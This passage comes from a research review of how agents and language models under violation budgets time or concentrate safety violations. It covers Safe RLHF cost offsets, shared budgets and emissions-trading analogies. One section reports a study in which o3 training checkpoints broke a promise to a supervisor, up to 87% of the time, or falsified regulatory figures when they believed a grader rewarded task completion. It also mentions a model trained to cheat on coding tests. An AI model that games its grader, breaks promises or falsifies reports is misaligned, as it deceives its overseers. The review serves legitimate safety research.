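Another possibility is that Tetteh and Fleming trained their agents too little, for only a million steps. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that neither of its two methods met a mean budget of 25 on PointGoal after a million steps, but one did after three million, with a mean cost of 23.3. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents for 500 million steps on similar tasks in a faster simulator. PPO-Lagrangian kept its mean cost below 25 in 96% of their environments,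 although its rewards were often low.

However, more training did not always help. Eckel and colleagues trained five algorithms on PointGoal1 for ten million steps, and all still exceeded the mean budget, with costs from 27 to 65. The differences between these studies could come from the simulator, the settings or the training method. None of the three studies measured the worst tenth of episodes, so they don't show whether longer training would shrink the tails in Tetteh and Fleming's results.

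Agents also tend to violate more while they are adapting. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found short bursts of violations when agents met unfamiliar conditions during training. Other agents can adapt to a new task without further training by using their record of earlier episodes. In every environment in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one such method, A-Lag, exceeded its budget more often in the first episode than in later ones because it had not yet adapted.

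The multiplier can also make an agent alternate between high-cost and safe periods during training. *CSPO* (2026) measures how many rounds of training it takes for an agent's average cost to return to its limit. The paper's method produced smaller swings in cost and recovered faster than Lagrangian methods. Real training can therefore produce a milder form of the alternation that theory predicts in the limiting case, even though the agent is not responding to any date or reset.

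### A test that moves the reset

No published experiment appears to change only the period over which violations are counted. The closest studies use budget periods or compliance dates for other purposes. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained an agent to maintain three bridges over 20 years with a budget that refilled every four years, but the budget limited spending rather than violations, and the refill period stayed the same. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Gas Offset Credit Markets* (2025) includes explicit compliance dates, but its agents choose when to trade or generate credits, not when to commit violations.

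A direct test would give the agent equally good opportunities at every step. The earlier example of an expiring budget would work if the task continued through many resets. In that example, each violation gains 6 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 1. The agent can see the time and its remaining budget, and a violation affects only its gain and that budget. The simulator blocks further violations once the budget is gone, so even a badly trained agent can't exceed the limit.

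The table gives the patterns that would earn the most reward under different counting rules. The first three rules permit the same total number of violations. Under all three, the agent should wait for a gain of 6 until it has just enough steps left to use its remaining budget.

| Counting rule | Best pattern |
|---|---|
| One violation per five steps, with resets after steps 5, 10, 15 and so on | 66% of violations at steps 5, 10, 15 and so on |
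| The same limit, with resets after steps 7, 12, 17 and so on | 66% at steps 7, 12, 17 and so on, and 8% at steps 10, 15, 20 and so on |
| Two violations per ten steps, with resets after steps 10, 20, 30 and so on | 62% in the last two steps before each reset |
| One more violation allowed every five steps, with unused budget carried over and a reading every five steps | No reason to violate more just before a reading |

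A shift in violations from steps 5, 10 and 15 to steps 7, 12 and 17 would show that the counting rule caused the timing. An agent that ignored the reset and picked a step at random would commit 20% of its violations at each position in the five-step window. It would earn an average of 1.5 per window, compared with about 3.05 for the best policy. This difference would give the agent a substantial reward for learning the pattern, so a clear failure to learn it would be informative.

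The fourth rule separates a reset from an inspection. A peak before the reading would suggest that the agent had learned to respond to the inspection or that the experiment had a flaw, such as a count that missed some violations.

A rolling limit, such as at most one violation in any five consecutive steps, would be another useful comparison because it has no reset date for the agent to exploit. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026) studies such limits in a simpler setting, where actions don't change the agent's surroundings. It proves that, for one class of these limits, the best behaviour need not change over time if the total number of steps is a multiple of the window's length.

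The experimenter should move the reset date in two ways. Training new agents with a different date would show whether training produces the peak under either schedule. Changing the date only after training, and showing the agent the new date, would test whether the agent uses that information or has learned a fixed rhythm. An agent trained on only one schedule might not understand a new one, so training should include several. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* offers a precedent because some of its methods train one agent with many budgets and adjust a separate penalty for each. Hiding the clock and the remaining budget from another group of agents would test whether the peak depends on seeing them.

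Each condition would need several training runs. Tomilin and colleagues found that with three runs, the 95% confidence interval for an agent's final score extended about 40% on either side of the mean. With five runs it fell to 22%, and further runs narrowed it less. They used ten runs for most of their comparisons, which would be feasible in a task this simple.

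## Do language models choose when to break a rule?

Language models trained under a limit on average harm can give unsafe answers to some prompts if they give very safe answers to others. This concentrates violations in particular prompts, but is not evidence of strategic timing, because the model answers each prompt without seeing a running count of violations. Agents that can see their remaining budget for tool use adjust to it, and some models break promises far more often when they believe a grader rewards finishing the task. None of these experiments gave a model a budget of violations and recorded when it chose to commit them.

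### An average limit on harm

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training adjusts the language model to earn higher predicted scores. But when someone asks for help with a crime, the most helpful response may also be the most harmful.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) therefore had workers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They ranked responses once on each measure, and marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which gives harmful responses a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

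Dai and colleagues first aimed for a harm score of zero or less on every response. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limited the average score instead. This makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) in which each prompt and its response form one episode, and an adjustable multiplier enforces the limit. Later methods also limit the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the model meets the limit, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against harm while the model generates text, without retraining it.

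### How safe answers pay for unsafe ones

Suppose a model answers three prompts with costs of −10, −8 and 12. The average is −2, which meets a limit of zero even though the third answer is harmful. If a more cautious first answer lowered its cost to −16, the third answer's cost could rise to 18 without changing the average.

This is possible because costs can be negative. If each violation had a cost of 1 and everything else had a cost of 0, as in the earlier examples, an extra-safe answer could not offset a violation. The three answers would have costs of 0, 0 and 1, and only a budget of at least one violation in three would permit them. Even then, the same prompt could receive a harmful answer every time.

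The threshold rule predicts which prompts receive unsafe answers. Suppose the multiplier is 0.5, and an unsafe answer adds 20 to the cost of either of two prompts. If it adds 6 to the reward on prompt A and 15 on prompt B, the gain per unit of cost is 0.3 for A and 0.75 for B, so the model should answer only B unsafely, whenever it arrives. A day with many prompts like B would have many violations, but their timing would depend on when users sent those prompts.

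### Measuring the offset

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) named this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In one experiment, they started with a model that already met the average limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under that limit did not make it safer.

The alternative, RePO, replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging. The costs in the three-prompt example become 0, 0 and 12, with an average of 4, and the model can reduce that average only by improving the third answer. RePO trains the model for helpfulness alone on safe responses and adds a penalty for unsafe ones. The penalty's weight rises, up to a fixed maximum, as long as any unsafe responses remain.

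Peng and colleagues compared the methods on two small language models. The first three columns of results come from automatic reward and cost models, and the last comes from GPT-4's judgments on a partly different set of prompts.

| Starting model | Further training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe responses | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
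| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Both Safe RLHF models had average costs well below zero, yet 9% and 23% of their responses were unsafe. RePO reduced both percentages, but it also reduced the average cost, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from preventing safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones.

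*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that the average can mislead. Its method ranks a model's responses by cost and compares them, rank by rank, with those of the model before reinforcement learning. A version that considered only the highest-cost responses produced 97% safe responses, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, despite a higher average cost. Choosing between the two by average cost would therefore have favored Safe RLHF, which produced more unsafe responses.

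That version was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, according to the reward model. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred that version's response in 29% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 25%, and rated the rest as ties. Two other versions of the method produced fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF, so considering more than the average did not always improve safety.

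### A separate price for each prompt

A single multiplier gives harm the same penalty weight on every prompt. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) gave each training example its own limit and multiplier, so the penalty could rise on a difficult prompt without rising on the others. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones. In the worst 5% of test examples, the average violation was 0.31 with a limit on the average across examples and 0.09 with separate limits. The model trained with separate limits also stayed closer to the helpful model used as its reference.

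Hounie and colleagues tested a stricter average limit on a different task, ranking search results, and found that it left the largest violations in place. The model improved mainly on examples that were already easy.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that applying the limit to every response would make training brittle, because training would focus on the worst violation. They penalise the model only when its average cost exceeds the limit. In the three-prompt example, their penalty would be zero because the average is −2, whereas RePO would still penalise the third answer. But their cost scores run from 0 to 1, so a very safe answer can't earn the large credit it does in the example.

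Limits on individual responses also depend more on accurate scoring than limits on an average do. Pandit and colleagues describe a novelist who asked how a character could pick a lock. The response advised calling a locksmith or waiting, but Safe RLHF's cost model scored it as unsafe. Training under a limit on each response would push the model away from this harmless answer, while other responses can dilute the error in an average.

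### When the count is wrong or the limit is loose

Harm can remain uneven even when safe answers have no negative cost. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a model that takes images and text as input, with separate 10% limits on harmful assistance and on refusing harmless requests. An automatic scorer estimated the probability of each, so costs ranged from 0 to 1.

| Harmful test prompts | Harmful answers without a budget | With a budget and corrected scores |
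|---|---|---|
| All of the main test set | 8.9% | 4.8% |
| Image-based attacks from one benchmark in that set | 18.1% | 10.1% |
| HADES, a separate benchmark of image-based attacks | 28.9% | 12.8% |

The budget reduced harm in every row, but the rate on HADES was more than twice the rate on the main test set. A user who sent only prompts like those in HADES would see a much higher rate of harm than the overall figure. The higher rate on HADES is not necessarily an offset learned in training, because HADES was not part of the training data and its attacks may be harder to recognise.

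Han also tried a looser limit of 20% on harm. In that run, the multiplier returned to zero about two-thirds of the way through training, and the final model gave harmful answers to 12.0% of test prompts, almost the same as the 12.2% without a budget. This resembles how the power plants ran their pollution controls less when permits were cheap.

Inaccurate scores had the same effect. Han lowered the scores that the budget used without changing their order, so the scorer still ranked responses correctly but underestimated how often harm occurred. The multiplier fell to zero, and harmful answers rose from 7.5% to 12.2%, on average over three runs. The model became less safe because the count was too low, and this didn't require the model to detect that harm was being counted.

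### Agents that can see what is left

Unlike a model that answers separate prompts, a language-model agent may have to manage a fixed budget of web searches, other tool calls or tokens (the units of text it generates) over the many steps of a task. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) includes the remaining tool calls and tokens in the agent's state and updates these counts after every step.

*Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (2026) puts this information in the prompt. At each step, the agent chooses between a cheap language model and an expensive one. The prompt gives the number of expensive calls and steps remaining, and instructs the agent to consider when the expensive model would be most valuable. Once the agent has used up its expensive calls, it can call only the cheap model. This is the expiring-budget problem from earlier, with expensive calls in place of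 violations.

Seeing how much of its budget is left can change an agent's behaviour. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that agents with a budget tracker chose different strategies when they had a lot left than when they had little. In one example, an agent without the tracker ran one direct search after another, quickly used up its resources and failed to answer correctly. An agent can therefore use up its budget early because it ignores the limit, and showing it the budget can encourage it to save some.

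Keeping track of a budget is a separate skill from completing tasks. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested five leading agents in four environments. At each step, an agent had to predict a range for its remaining budget and warn if it was unlikely to finish. The correlation between an agent's general strength and its budget awareness was only about 0.35. Lin and colleagues also found that training can improve budget awareness, so current agents' poor budgeting may not last.

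These budgets cover resources that the designer wants the agent to use. An agent that saves searches for difficult questions may still refuse to break a safety rule, however much of a violation budget remains. The experiments therefore show that some agents can adjust their behavior to the budget they have left, but they do not show that these agents would time safety violations in the same way.

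The design of *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) could help test this. An agent has $10,000 to spend on tool calls over 500 questions, and the price per call varies from zero to $10,000. At $100 per call, it can afford a call on one question in five. In one version, the agent can see how many calls remain, while in another it has to work that out from the price and the number of calls so far. A researcher could replace the tool calls with a harmless action that the rules forbid, then add a reset and vary when it happens, as in the test described earlier.

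### When a model believes that rule-breaking earns reward

A model may also decide whether to break a rule based on how it expects a grader to judge the result. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes a grader rewards. The grader may be a program that scores responses in training or a monitor that checks them later. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model can behave exactly like one that follows the developer's intentions.

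Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards completing tasks while the company's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. If they had stated the preferences in a prompt instead, a model might have recognised that as a test.

Each copy then received a coding task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. The copy could keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The models came from an early and a late stage of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

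| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief about what the grader rewarded changed how often it broke its promise by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. Before reading any of the documents, the late model already broke its promise about 87% of the time. Most of the late difference therefore came from the model keeping its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which models could falsify figures in a regulatory report, also showed a small difference early in training and a large one later.

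Later models might simply learn more from the documents, whatever they describe. To check this, Højmark and colleagues set the preferences of graders, users, company leadership and European law against one another over harmless choices of coding style. As training progressed, models increasingly sided with the grader, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

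Training that rewards cheating can make a model's beliefs about the grader influence its choices more. In the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model, these beliefs shifted the choice of coding style by 33 percentage points. In a version trained to cheat on coding tests, they shifted it by 86 points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

These results show that behaviour depends on context, not that models spend a violation budget strategically. The models had no set number of promises they could break, no running count of broken promises and no date when the count would reset, and each copy kept one set of beliefs throughout. The tests varied what the grader rewarded, but not whether anyone was watching.

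However, a model's violations could cluster without any budget if its beliefs changed over time. Suppose the late model faced 100 such choices while it believed that the grader rewarded task completion, then 100 more while it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. At the measured rates, it would break 87 promises in the first period and 9 in the second, so 91% of the violations would fall in the first half. Changing what the grader appears to reward should move that cluster, but changing the size of a violation budget should not, unless the model also tracked how much of the budget remained.

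## Where do violations go when many agents share a budget?

A company that runs many agents may set a single limit for all of them. If $C_i$ is the total cost of agent $i$, and $N$ agents share a budget $D$, the joint constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}C_i\Big]\le D .$$

A shared budget doesn't limit how many violations any one agent commits or when it commits them. Training that maximises the agents' combined reward, or a market in which they can trade shares of the budget, moves violations to the agents that gain most from them. If each agent instead pursues its own reward and none has a reserved share, each has a reason to use the budget before the others do.

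### Sharing by price

Suppose agents A and B share a budget of ten violations a day. A gains 20 from its first violation and B gains 14 from its first, and each gains one less from every further violation. If each commits five, they gain 150 in total. The best split gives eight to A and two to B, for a total of 159.

A single multiplier produces this split because it applies the same penalty per violation to both agents. At a penalty of 12.5, A gains from its eighth violation but not its ninth, while B stops after two. Trading allowances produces the same split. If each agent starts with five allowances, B's fifth is worth 10 to B but 15 to A, so both gain if B sells it to A for 12.5. They keep trading until B has sold three.

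Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, uses a similar example to show when such a split does harm. Two plants are each allowed to emit 50 units, and cutting emissions costs one of them much more than the other. After trading, the high-cost plant emits 75 units and the low-cost plant 25. This is harmless for carbon dioxide because it mixes evenly in the atmosphere. But if the plants emit a chemical that is toxic to nearby life above 50 units, trading makes one site dangerous even though total emissions stay at 100.

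If agent A handles medical records and agent B sorts holiday photos, moving three violations from B to A could do far more harm than the extra 9 units of reward are worth. If A works only at night, the move also concentrates violations at night.

### Sharing by speed

Suppose two agents share a budget with one violation left, and a monitor will block any further ones. An agent gains 2 by violating now or 3 by violating in an hour. If both try at the same time, which one succeeds is random. The table shows their expected gains.

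| | B acts now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A acts now | 1 each | A gains 2, B gains 0 |
| A waits | A gains 0, B gains 2 | 1.5 each |

A and B each gain more by acting now, whatever the other does, so both act now and their combined gain is 2 instead of 3. If the designer had reserved the violation for one agent, that agent would have waited. The rush is strategic timing because only the sharing rule causes it, while the task itself rewards waiting.

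Agents that share one reward have no incentive to race for the budget, because they do better together by waiting. A fixed penalty per violation also removes the race, since one agent's violation doesn't stop the other from committing its own later for the same penalty. The danger is greatest when agents have separate rewards, can see the remaining budget and face a hard cap.

### When agents react to the same trigger

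Even if every agent violates rarely, many may do so at the same moment. Suppose each of $N$ agents violates with probability $p$ at any given moment, and the correlation between any two agents is $\rho$. The expected number of violations is $Np$, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from that average, is

$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)\,\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big]} .$$

With 1,000 agents that each violate 1% of the time, the expected number of violations is 10. The standard deviation is about 3 if the agents are independent, about 10 at a correlation of 0.01, and about 32 at a correlation of 0.1. Small correlations matter because there are so many pairs of agents.

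A shared trigger can produce a correlation of 0.1 between agents' violations. Suppose the trigger appears in about 9% of moments, each agent has about an 11% chance of violating when it appears, and no agent violates at any other time. Then there are no violations in 91% of moments and about 109 at once in each of the others. The total exceeds 25 in 9% of moments, but if the agents were independent, it would exceed 25 in fewer than one in 50,000 moments.

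A rarer trigger can cause a larger burst with the same average and correlation. If it appears in 1% of moments and raises each agent's probability of violating to about 32%, about 320 agents violate together, compared with about seven at other times. An overseer who knew only the average and the correlation couldn't tell these two cases apart.

The joint constraint doesn't detect any of this, because the expected total is 10 in every case. Individual limits don't help either, because all 1,000 agents can keep their own rates at or below 1% and still commit their violations together.

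Copies of one language model are likely to react alike because they share weights. Suppose 1,000 copies of the late-stage o3 model faced the promise-keeping test described earlier, and all switched from believing that the grader rewarded honesty to believing it rewarded finishing the task. At the measured rates, broken promises would rise from about 90 to about 870. The agents wouldn't need to communicate for this to happen, just as power plants ran harder on the same hot day without agreeing to.

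### Did trading concentrate pollution in particular places?

Whether trading creates a hot spot depends on which polluters find it expensive to cut emissions. Before the Acid Rain Program began, analysts feared that trading would let certain Midwestern plants keep polluting and concentrate acid rain in parts of the East. Weisbach recounts that this didn't happen, because those plants were old and so among the cheapest to replace with cleaner technology. Trading moved pollution away from the places that worried people most, but only because of where the old plants were.

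Fowlie, Holland and Mansur (2011), in *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?*, tested for hot spots under RECLAIM, the Los Angeles market for nitrogen oxides. They compared RECLAIM with conventional regulation, which sets limits or requires equipment plant by plant. They matched each RECLAIM facility with three Californian facilities that had stayed under conventional rules, were in the same industry and had similar emissions before the market opened. All were in areas that failed the federal ozone standard.

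Between 1990–1993 and 2004–2005, emissions fell by about 21 tons a year more at RECLAIM facilities than at their matches, or about 20% of what the RECLAIM facilities had originally emitted. Fowlie and colleagues found no evidence that the size of the reduction depended on the income or ethnicity of nearby residents. They also mapped emissions within two miles of each facility and found that almost every affected neighbourhood had lower emissions than it would have had under the conventional rules. The few with higher emissions were slightly richer than average, with household incomes of about $52,000 compared with $47,000.

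But under RECLAIM, facilities near the coast, where pollution tended to be worse, could buy permits only from other coastal facilities. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened without that restriction.

Mansur and Sheriff (2019), in *Do Pollution Markets Harm Low Income and Minority Communities?*, also compared RECLAIM with conventional regulation. They found that trading benefited every demographic group relative to the old rules and made the overall distribution of emissions more equitable, even after they allowed for the fall in total emissions. But they also found that upper-income and white residents had better distributions than other groups, so a market can benefit every group and still leave some with more pollution than others.

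Research on California's carbon market, which opened in 2013, has produced more disagreement. Carbon dioxide does no particular harm near its source, but the facilities that emit it also release soot and nitrogen oxides. In *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?*, Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2020) compared facilities in the market with smaller California facilities that fell below its threshold of 25,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year. The two groups' trends already differed before 2013, so Hernandez-Cortes and Meng assumed that this difference would have continued without the market.

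On that basis, Hernandez-Cortes and Meng estimate that the market cut emissions of greenhouse gases, soot and nitrogen oxides by 3–9% a year between 2012 and 2017. They then used a model of wind and terrain to work out where the pollution went. The gap between disadvantaged and other communities in exposure to pollution from these facilities narrowed by 6–10% a year. It had been widening before the market opened. The gap still widened for a few disadvantaged areas in Los Angeles County.

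*Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity* (Cushing, Blaustein-Rejto and colleagues, 2018) compared 2013–2015 with 2011–2012 and reached a less favourable result, with 52% of regulated facilities reporting higher in-state greenhouse gas emissions after trading began. According to Grist's *How California can make its cap and trade program more equitable*, neighbourhoods within 2.5 miles of a regulated facility had a 34% higher proportion of residents of colour than areas farther away. Inside Climate News' *Why Do Environmental Justice Advocates Oppose Carbon Markets?* cites a ProPublica investigation that found carbon emissions from the state's oil and gas industry had risen 3.5% since the market began.

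These comparisons use the years before the market as their benchmark, so they can't separate the market's effect from other changes, such as economic growth. Most facilities could have emitted more than before, but less than they would have without the market. The share of facilities with higher emissions also doesn't show how much each facility's emissions changed. If 52 facilities each emitted one ton more and 48 each emitted ten tons less, most would have increased their emissions while the total fell by 428 tons.

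The comparison with unregulated facilities is better evidence of what the market caused, though it depends on the assumption about trends. The before-and-after figures still matter because they track the emissions that residents actually breathe. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng's results became unstable when they assumed that pollution stayed within a facility's zip code or a fixed distance, instead of modelling the wind. That is a reason for some caution about the two-mile map of RECLAIM. All of these studies use annual emissions, so none shows whether a neighbourhood's pollution arrived evenly or in bursts.

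### Shared limits in multi-agent training

Researchers have studied safety constraints for single agents much more than for groups. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multi-agent field as young, and three of the five open problems they propose concern it. One difficulty is that constraints can link the agents, so the safety of one agent's action depends on what the others do.

A designer can divide a joint budget into individual limits, each with its own multiplier. In the example of A and B, limits of five violations each would give A a multiplier between 15 and 16 and B one between 9 and 10. The designer could use this gap to predict which way violations would move if the two budgets were merged. With a single joint limit, which has one multiplier, the designer does not have to decide how to divide the budget but cannot control who commits the violations.

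Another approach has no budget to divide. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, require the whole group to stay safe at every moment. If $x(t)$ describes the state of all the agents together, the condition is

$$c(x(t))\le 0\quad\text{for all } t,$$

where $c$ is positive in unsafe states, such as a collision. The agents also minimise the sum of their individual costs, so they have no reason to race one another. During training, the method judges safety by the highest value of $c$ from the present onwards. That value is the same for a brief violation as for a long one of equal severity.

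Because $c$ depends on the joint state, it shows that two robots have collided but not which one caused the collision. Counting the collision against both robots would turn one event into two violations, and counting it against one would require a rule about fault. Separate acts, such as opening forbidden files, can be attributed to individual agents, but a total of ten could still mean one violation by each of ten agents or ten by a single agent. Researchers do not appear to have an established measure of how violations are distributed among agents that share a budget.

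### Proposals for tradable limits in AI

Current proposals for cap-and-trade in AI mostly cover computation, not violations. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose annual allowances for the power that companies use to run AI models for customers. Companies could sell unused allowances or bank them for later years. The aim is to reduce emissions and give smaller, more efficient companies something to sell.

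In their model, a company that uses $x$ units of computation suffers a performance loss of $1/x^k$ and pays $a$ per unit. A market adds a price $b$ for each unit, because using it means giving up the chance to sell it. The best amount of computation falls from

$$\left(\frac{k}{a}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}\quad\text{to}\quad\left(\frac{k}{a+b}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}.$$

With $k=1$, $a=0.01$ and $b=0.03$, it falls from 10 units to 5. The number of allowances a company receives doesn't affect this choice. A company with allowances for 10 units sells half of them, and one with allowances for 3 units buys enough for 2 more.

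However, the proof takes the price as given. If every company is identical and receives enough allowances for 10 units, then at a price of 0.03 all would want to sell and none to buy, so the price would fall to zero and each would use 10 units again. The reduction therefore depends on a tight cap. But Bornstein and Bedi would allocate allowances in proportion to each company's computation, so the total could grow with the industry. Weisbach classifies such systems as intensity standards, which limit the rate per unit of output instead of the total.

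The model also covers a single year and leaves out banking, so it doesn't predict when companies would use saved allowances. The theory of permit prices suggests that companies would save allowances for years when computation was especially valuable.

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph comes closer to limiting danger by proposing tradable permits for high-stakes training runs. Independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier for each developer, and auditors would check compliance at random. For example, the same run would require 50 permits from a developer with strong safeguards (a multiplier of 0.5) and 200 from one with weak safeguards (a multiplier of 2). Christoph concedes that computation is not itself harm, and that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold.

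Tomašev and colleagues made a different proposal in 2025. According to Bornstein and Bedi, it would use market mechanisms to govern transactions between AI agents and so reduce the risks from general intelligence spread across many systems. Pricing the services agents provide to one another would not in itself cap violations. If agents also had to buy the right to commit violations, the agents willing to pay most would commit them, as in the example of A and B.

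### Why regulators seldom allow trading elsewhere

In the United States, regulators use trading for fish catches, wetlands, fuel economy and many kinds of pollution, but rarely outside environmental law. Weisbach argues that trading works best when the harm is the same whoever causes it, regulators can measure it, the cost of reducing it varies widely, the market has many participants, and no moral objection or market failure makes trading inappropriate. Environmental rules also tend to have larger costs and benefits, which makes a market worth the expense of running. In some other areas, inertia may be the only obstacle to trading.

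Workplace safety is the closest of these cases to a violation budget. Under the scheme Weisbach considers, an employer whose workers suffered less harm than the standard allowed could sell safety credits to a more dangerous one. Trading could save money, because existing US safety rules cost from about $100,000 to $78 billion per life saved. But regulators protect workers partly because workers can't judge the risks themselves, and trading could concentrate danger in firms whose workers have little bargaining power. Weisbach still considers safety trading relatively promising if the market is well designed.

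If agents could trade their violation limits, a limit on each agent would become a limit on the average. Similarly, if a firm that paid $20 an hour could sell credits to one that paid $10, a $15 minimum wage would become a $15 average. A limit of five violations per agent protects the people who deal with each agent, but an average of five would not, because some agents could commit many more.

Weisbach describes several ways to limit hot spots. Regulators can allow trading only within zones where pollution does similar harm, forbid trades that push any place past a set level, or require more permits from polluters that do more damage. A maximum of six violations per agent would change the best split from eight for A and two for B to six and four, and lower the total gain only from 159 to 155. If the designer instead set an exchange rate that made A use two allowances per violation, the best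 split would be two for A and six for B, with a total gain of 108. The designer can set a maximum just by choosing a level that no agent should exceed, but needs an estimate of how much more harm A's violations do than B's to set the exchange rate.

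## Which training constraints prevent concentration?

Most of the stricter training methods don't restrict when violations happen, and neither does a maximum for each agent. These methods make very bad episodes rarer or rule them out, but still let an agent use its whole budget in one unbroken run of violations. A limit on the rate of violations prevents this, but it removes flexibility that some tasks need.

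### Penalising the worst episodes

To limit tail cost, a training method has to estimate how bad the worst episodes are. *BCPPO* (2026) distinguishes between methods that calculate this estimate from a sample of episodes and methods that learn the whole distribution of cost. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) does both.

A neural network first learns the quantiles of future cost for each action in each state. The 90% quantile, for example, is the level that future cost stays below 90% of the time. When the network learns this quantile, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size. This pushes the prediction up until only about 10% of outcomes exceed it. The average of the highest quantiles is the estimated tail cost of an action, and the policy learns to maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times this estimate. The multiplier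 then follows the costs of recent episodes:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha-d)\big),$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha$ is the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of those episodes and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment.

Keswani and colleagues prove that if the network's estimate of tail cost is within the budget $d$, the true tail cost is at most $d+e/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $e$ is the root-mean-square error in the quantiles. With a budget of 25, an error of 1 and $\alpha=0.1$, this bound is about 28. If only the estimated mean is within the budget, the bound is $(25+1)/0.1=260$. The tail guarantee is much tighter, but it depends on an error the designer can't observe directly.

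In a task where a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit, Keswani and colleagues report a return of 3,104 and a mean cost of 3.6, compared with 1,707 and 13.7 for SAC-Lagrangian. With a mean of 3.6, the worst tenth of episodes could still average 36, above the budget of 25. On HalfCheetah their mean cost was zero, so no episode had any cost.

Whether the worst episodes stay within budget may depend more on the task than on the tail estimate. When Tetteh and Fleming removed the tail estimate from OQ-SAC and penalised predicted mean cost instead, the worst tenth of episodes still came within budget on the running tasks where they tested this version. The full version failed to keep them within budget in the crowded arenas.

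How much return an agent loses under a tail limit depends on whether it can remember its past costs. *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) calculates this for a ten-step task in which riskier behaviour earns more. Without a limit, the best agent has a return of 25 and a cost of 25. The table shows the best returns with a limit of 15.

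| The limit of 15 applies to | Without memory of past cost | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| Mean of the worst half | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 9.40 | 13.93 |

Applying the limit to the worst tenth of outcomes instead of the mean lowers return by 37% for an agent without memory, but only 7% for one with memory. An agent with memory can take fewer risks after early violations and more after a start without them. But it can also use its memory to time violations, and a tail limit doesn't prevent this.

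### Giving the agent its remaining budget

If the agent's state includes its cost so far, training can penalise only the episodes that exceed the budget. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues leave an episode's reward $R$ unchanged if its cost $C$ is within the budget, and reduce the reward to $R-\lambda C$ otherwise.

In their example, two routes each have a cost of 5 and a reward of 8, a third has a cost of 3 and a reward of 3, and the budget is 4. An ordinary multiplier penalises all three routes, so it must exceed 2.5 before the agent prefers the third. Their penalty doesn't apply to the third route, so any value above 1 is enough. A strict cap also reduces the reward. An agent that must stay within the budget every time earns 3, while one that takes each higher-cost route 10% of the time earns an average of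 4 and keeps its average cost within the budget.

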